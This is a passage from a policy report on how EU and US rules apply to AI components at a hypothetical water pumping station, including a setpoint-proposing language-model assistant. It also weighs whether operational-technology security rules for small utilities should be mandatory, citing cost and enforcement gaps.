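CISA and its partners recommend the ETSI specification but warn that current AI standards mainly suit office IT and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. The IEC fields don't include a model version or the documents a model read, and ETSI's baseline doesn't cover how quickly a PLC must respond or how a pump should return to conventional control. A plant can combine the IEC and ETSI standards in a contract, but no single certificate would show that an AI component is safe to connect to the plant's process.

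### The pumping station in an EU state

Suppose the station belongs to a small private utility with 30 employees and €6 million in turnover. The utility is probably too small for NIS2 and is unlikely to be a designated critical entity. If the draft guidelines are adopted as written, the AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to it either. The product rules will still apply to its suppliers, but none of these laws would require the utility itself to keep an access log for the assistant.

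If a regional company with 300 employees owns the station instead, NIS2 applies. If the state has also designated the company as a critical entity, it has to classify each AI component under the AI Act:

| Component | Probable classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-detection model | Not high-risk, but open to dispute | A conventional alarm and the safety system can work without it. The answer could change if the supplier sells it as protection against burst pipes |
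| Maintenance model | Not high-risk | It resembles the Commission's gas-pipeline example |
| Language-model assistant | Not high-risk while it only proposes setpoints | It assists operators, and separate limits keep a bad proposal from endangering anyone |

The classification depends partly on the safeguards around the AI. If the company removed the operator's approval and the pressure limits, a failure of the assistant could endanger people, and the exemption for user assistance would no longer apply. If the company replaced the station's pressure sensor with an AI sensor, that sensor would be high-risk under the Commission's draft.

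For a high-risk system, the company should also check who the law considers the supplier, because a user who substantially modifies the system takes on the supplier's duties. Routine retraining that the supplier planned for and assessed beforehand wouldn't normally count as a substantial modification, but connecting the system to new equipment might.

### The pumping station in a US state

In the United States, the NERC standards don't apply to a waterworks. If the town has 8,000 residents, its utility had to certify its latest risk assessment by June 30, 2026, and must certify the next by June 30, 2031. If the station had connected the assistant in July 2026, almost five years could pass before federal law required a new assessment. A utility that serves 3,000 people has no such federal duty.

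In Montana, the station's owner would also have to decide whether AI "controls" the station. The state's law probably doesn't apply while the assistant only proposes a pressure, but it would be more likely to apply if the assistant could change the setpoint itself. If the law did apply, the owner would need a risk management policy but could choose its own logs and tests.

The 18 months suggested earlier for keeping the station's access log is longer than the AI Act, the grid standards and China's law require, so one log policy could work under all three. The Machinery Regulation requires a record to be kept for five years, but that record has far fewer entries.

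### Should the rules be mandatory?

Voluntary guidance lets a plant spend its money on reducing its own biggest risks. A mandatory yearly active scan could damage an old PLC for little benefit, while a careful review of the PLC's program might find more. Detailed laws also take years to change.

But many plants have neglected basic measures that the guidance has long recommended. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were needlessly open to the internet, had default passwords or none, or shared a network with other systems. A clear minimum standard could address these weaknesses without dictating how engineers test controllers.

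The OT Cyber Coalition, a US industry group, argues for more binding rules. In October 2026 it urged CISA to issue a directive on federal agencies' OT, covering inventories, separate networks, remote access, tested backups and a named official responsible for them. The directive wouldn't bind non-federal operators, such as a town's waterworks, but the group expects it to show them good practice.

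The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on November 17, 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-based defences for OT, and resilience during disruptions. The recommendations draw on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The IT Nerd (2026), a technology blog, writes in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that the coalition wants stronger secure-by-design requirements, protection for equipment that can't be patched, and better funding for operators with few resources.

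The coalition's members would profit from some of these measures. Its founders, Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, all sell OT security products or services. Subsidies for AI-based defences could bring them customers directly. They gain much less from changing a default password or naming a responsible official, so their support for those measures is easier to trust.

John Strand, who owns the security-testing firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the advice was excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He argues that such reports overlook how hard it is to replace or even isolate old systems, since taking one offline could interrupt water or power. His objection applies more strongly to rules that demand new equipment or separate networks by a fixed date than to rules on keeping logs, because a plant can often record an old controller's network traffic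 without modifying the controller.

Mandatory rules also fail if nobody enforces them. Greig reports that two years after the deadline, US auditors found that only seven of 22 federal civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) also covers the agencies' failure to take mandated security steps. In 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic requirements of section 1433. If operators don't complete a risk assessment every five years, requiring one every year would make no difference without inspectors, help or money.

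In 2023 the EPA told US states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. It withdrew the requirement that October after several states and two water associations challenged it in court, partly over the EPA's authority and the cost. That left utilities with voluntary help and the assessment due every five years.

Cost is a serious problem for small utilities because much of it is fixed. If a yearly bench test by outside specialists cost $30,000, a utility with 2,000 connections would pay $15 per connection, while one with 200,000 would pay 15 cents. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that differences in resources strongly affect how well operators can manage AI risks. It calls for programmes that give poorer operators money, data and skilled staff.

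Mandatory rules are therefore easiest to justify for measures that are cheap, depend little on the plant's design and help others when an attack spreads, such as keeping access logs for 18 months, reporting serious incidents and changing default passwords. Requiring penetration tests and AI red teaming at every plant each year is harder to justify. A regulator could require them only where an AI component can change the process, and pay for shared test benches that small utilities could book for a few days a year.
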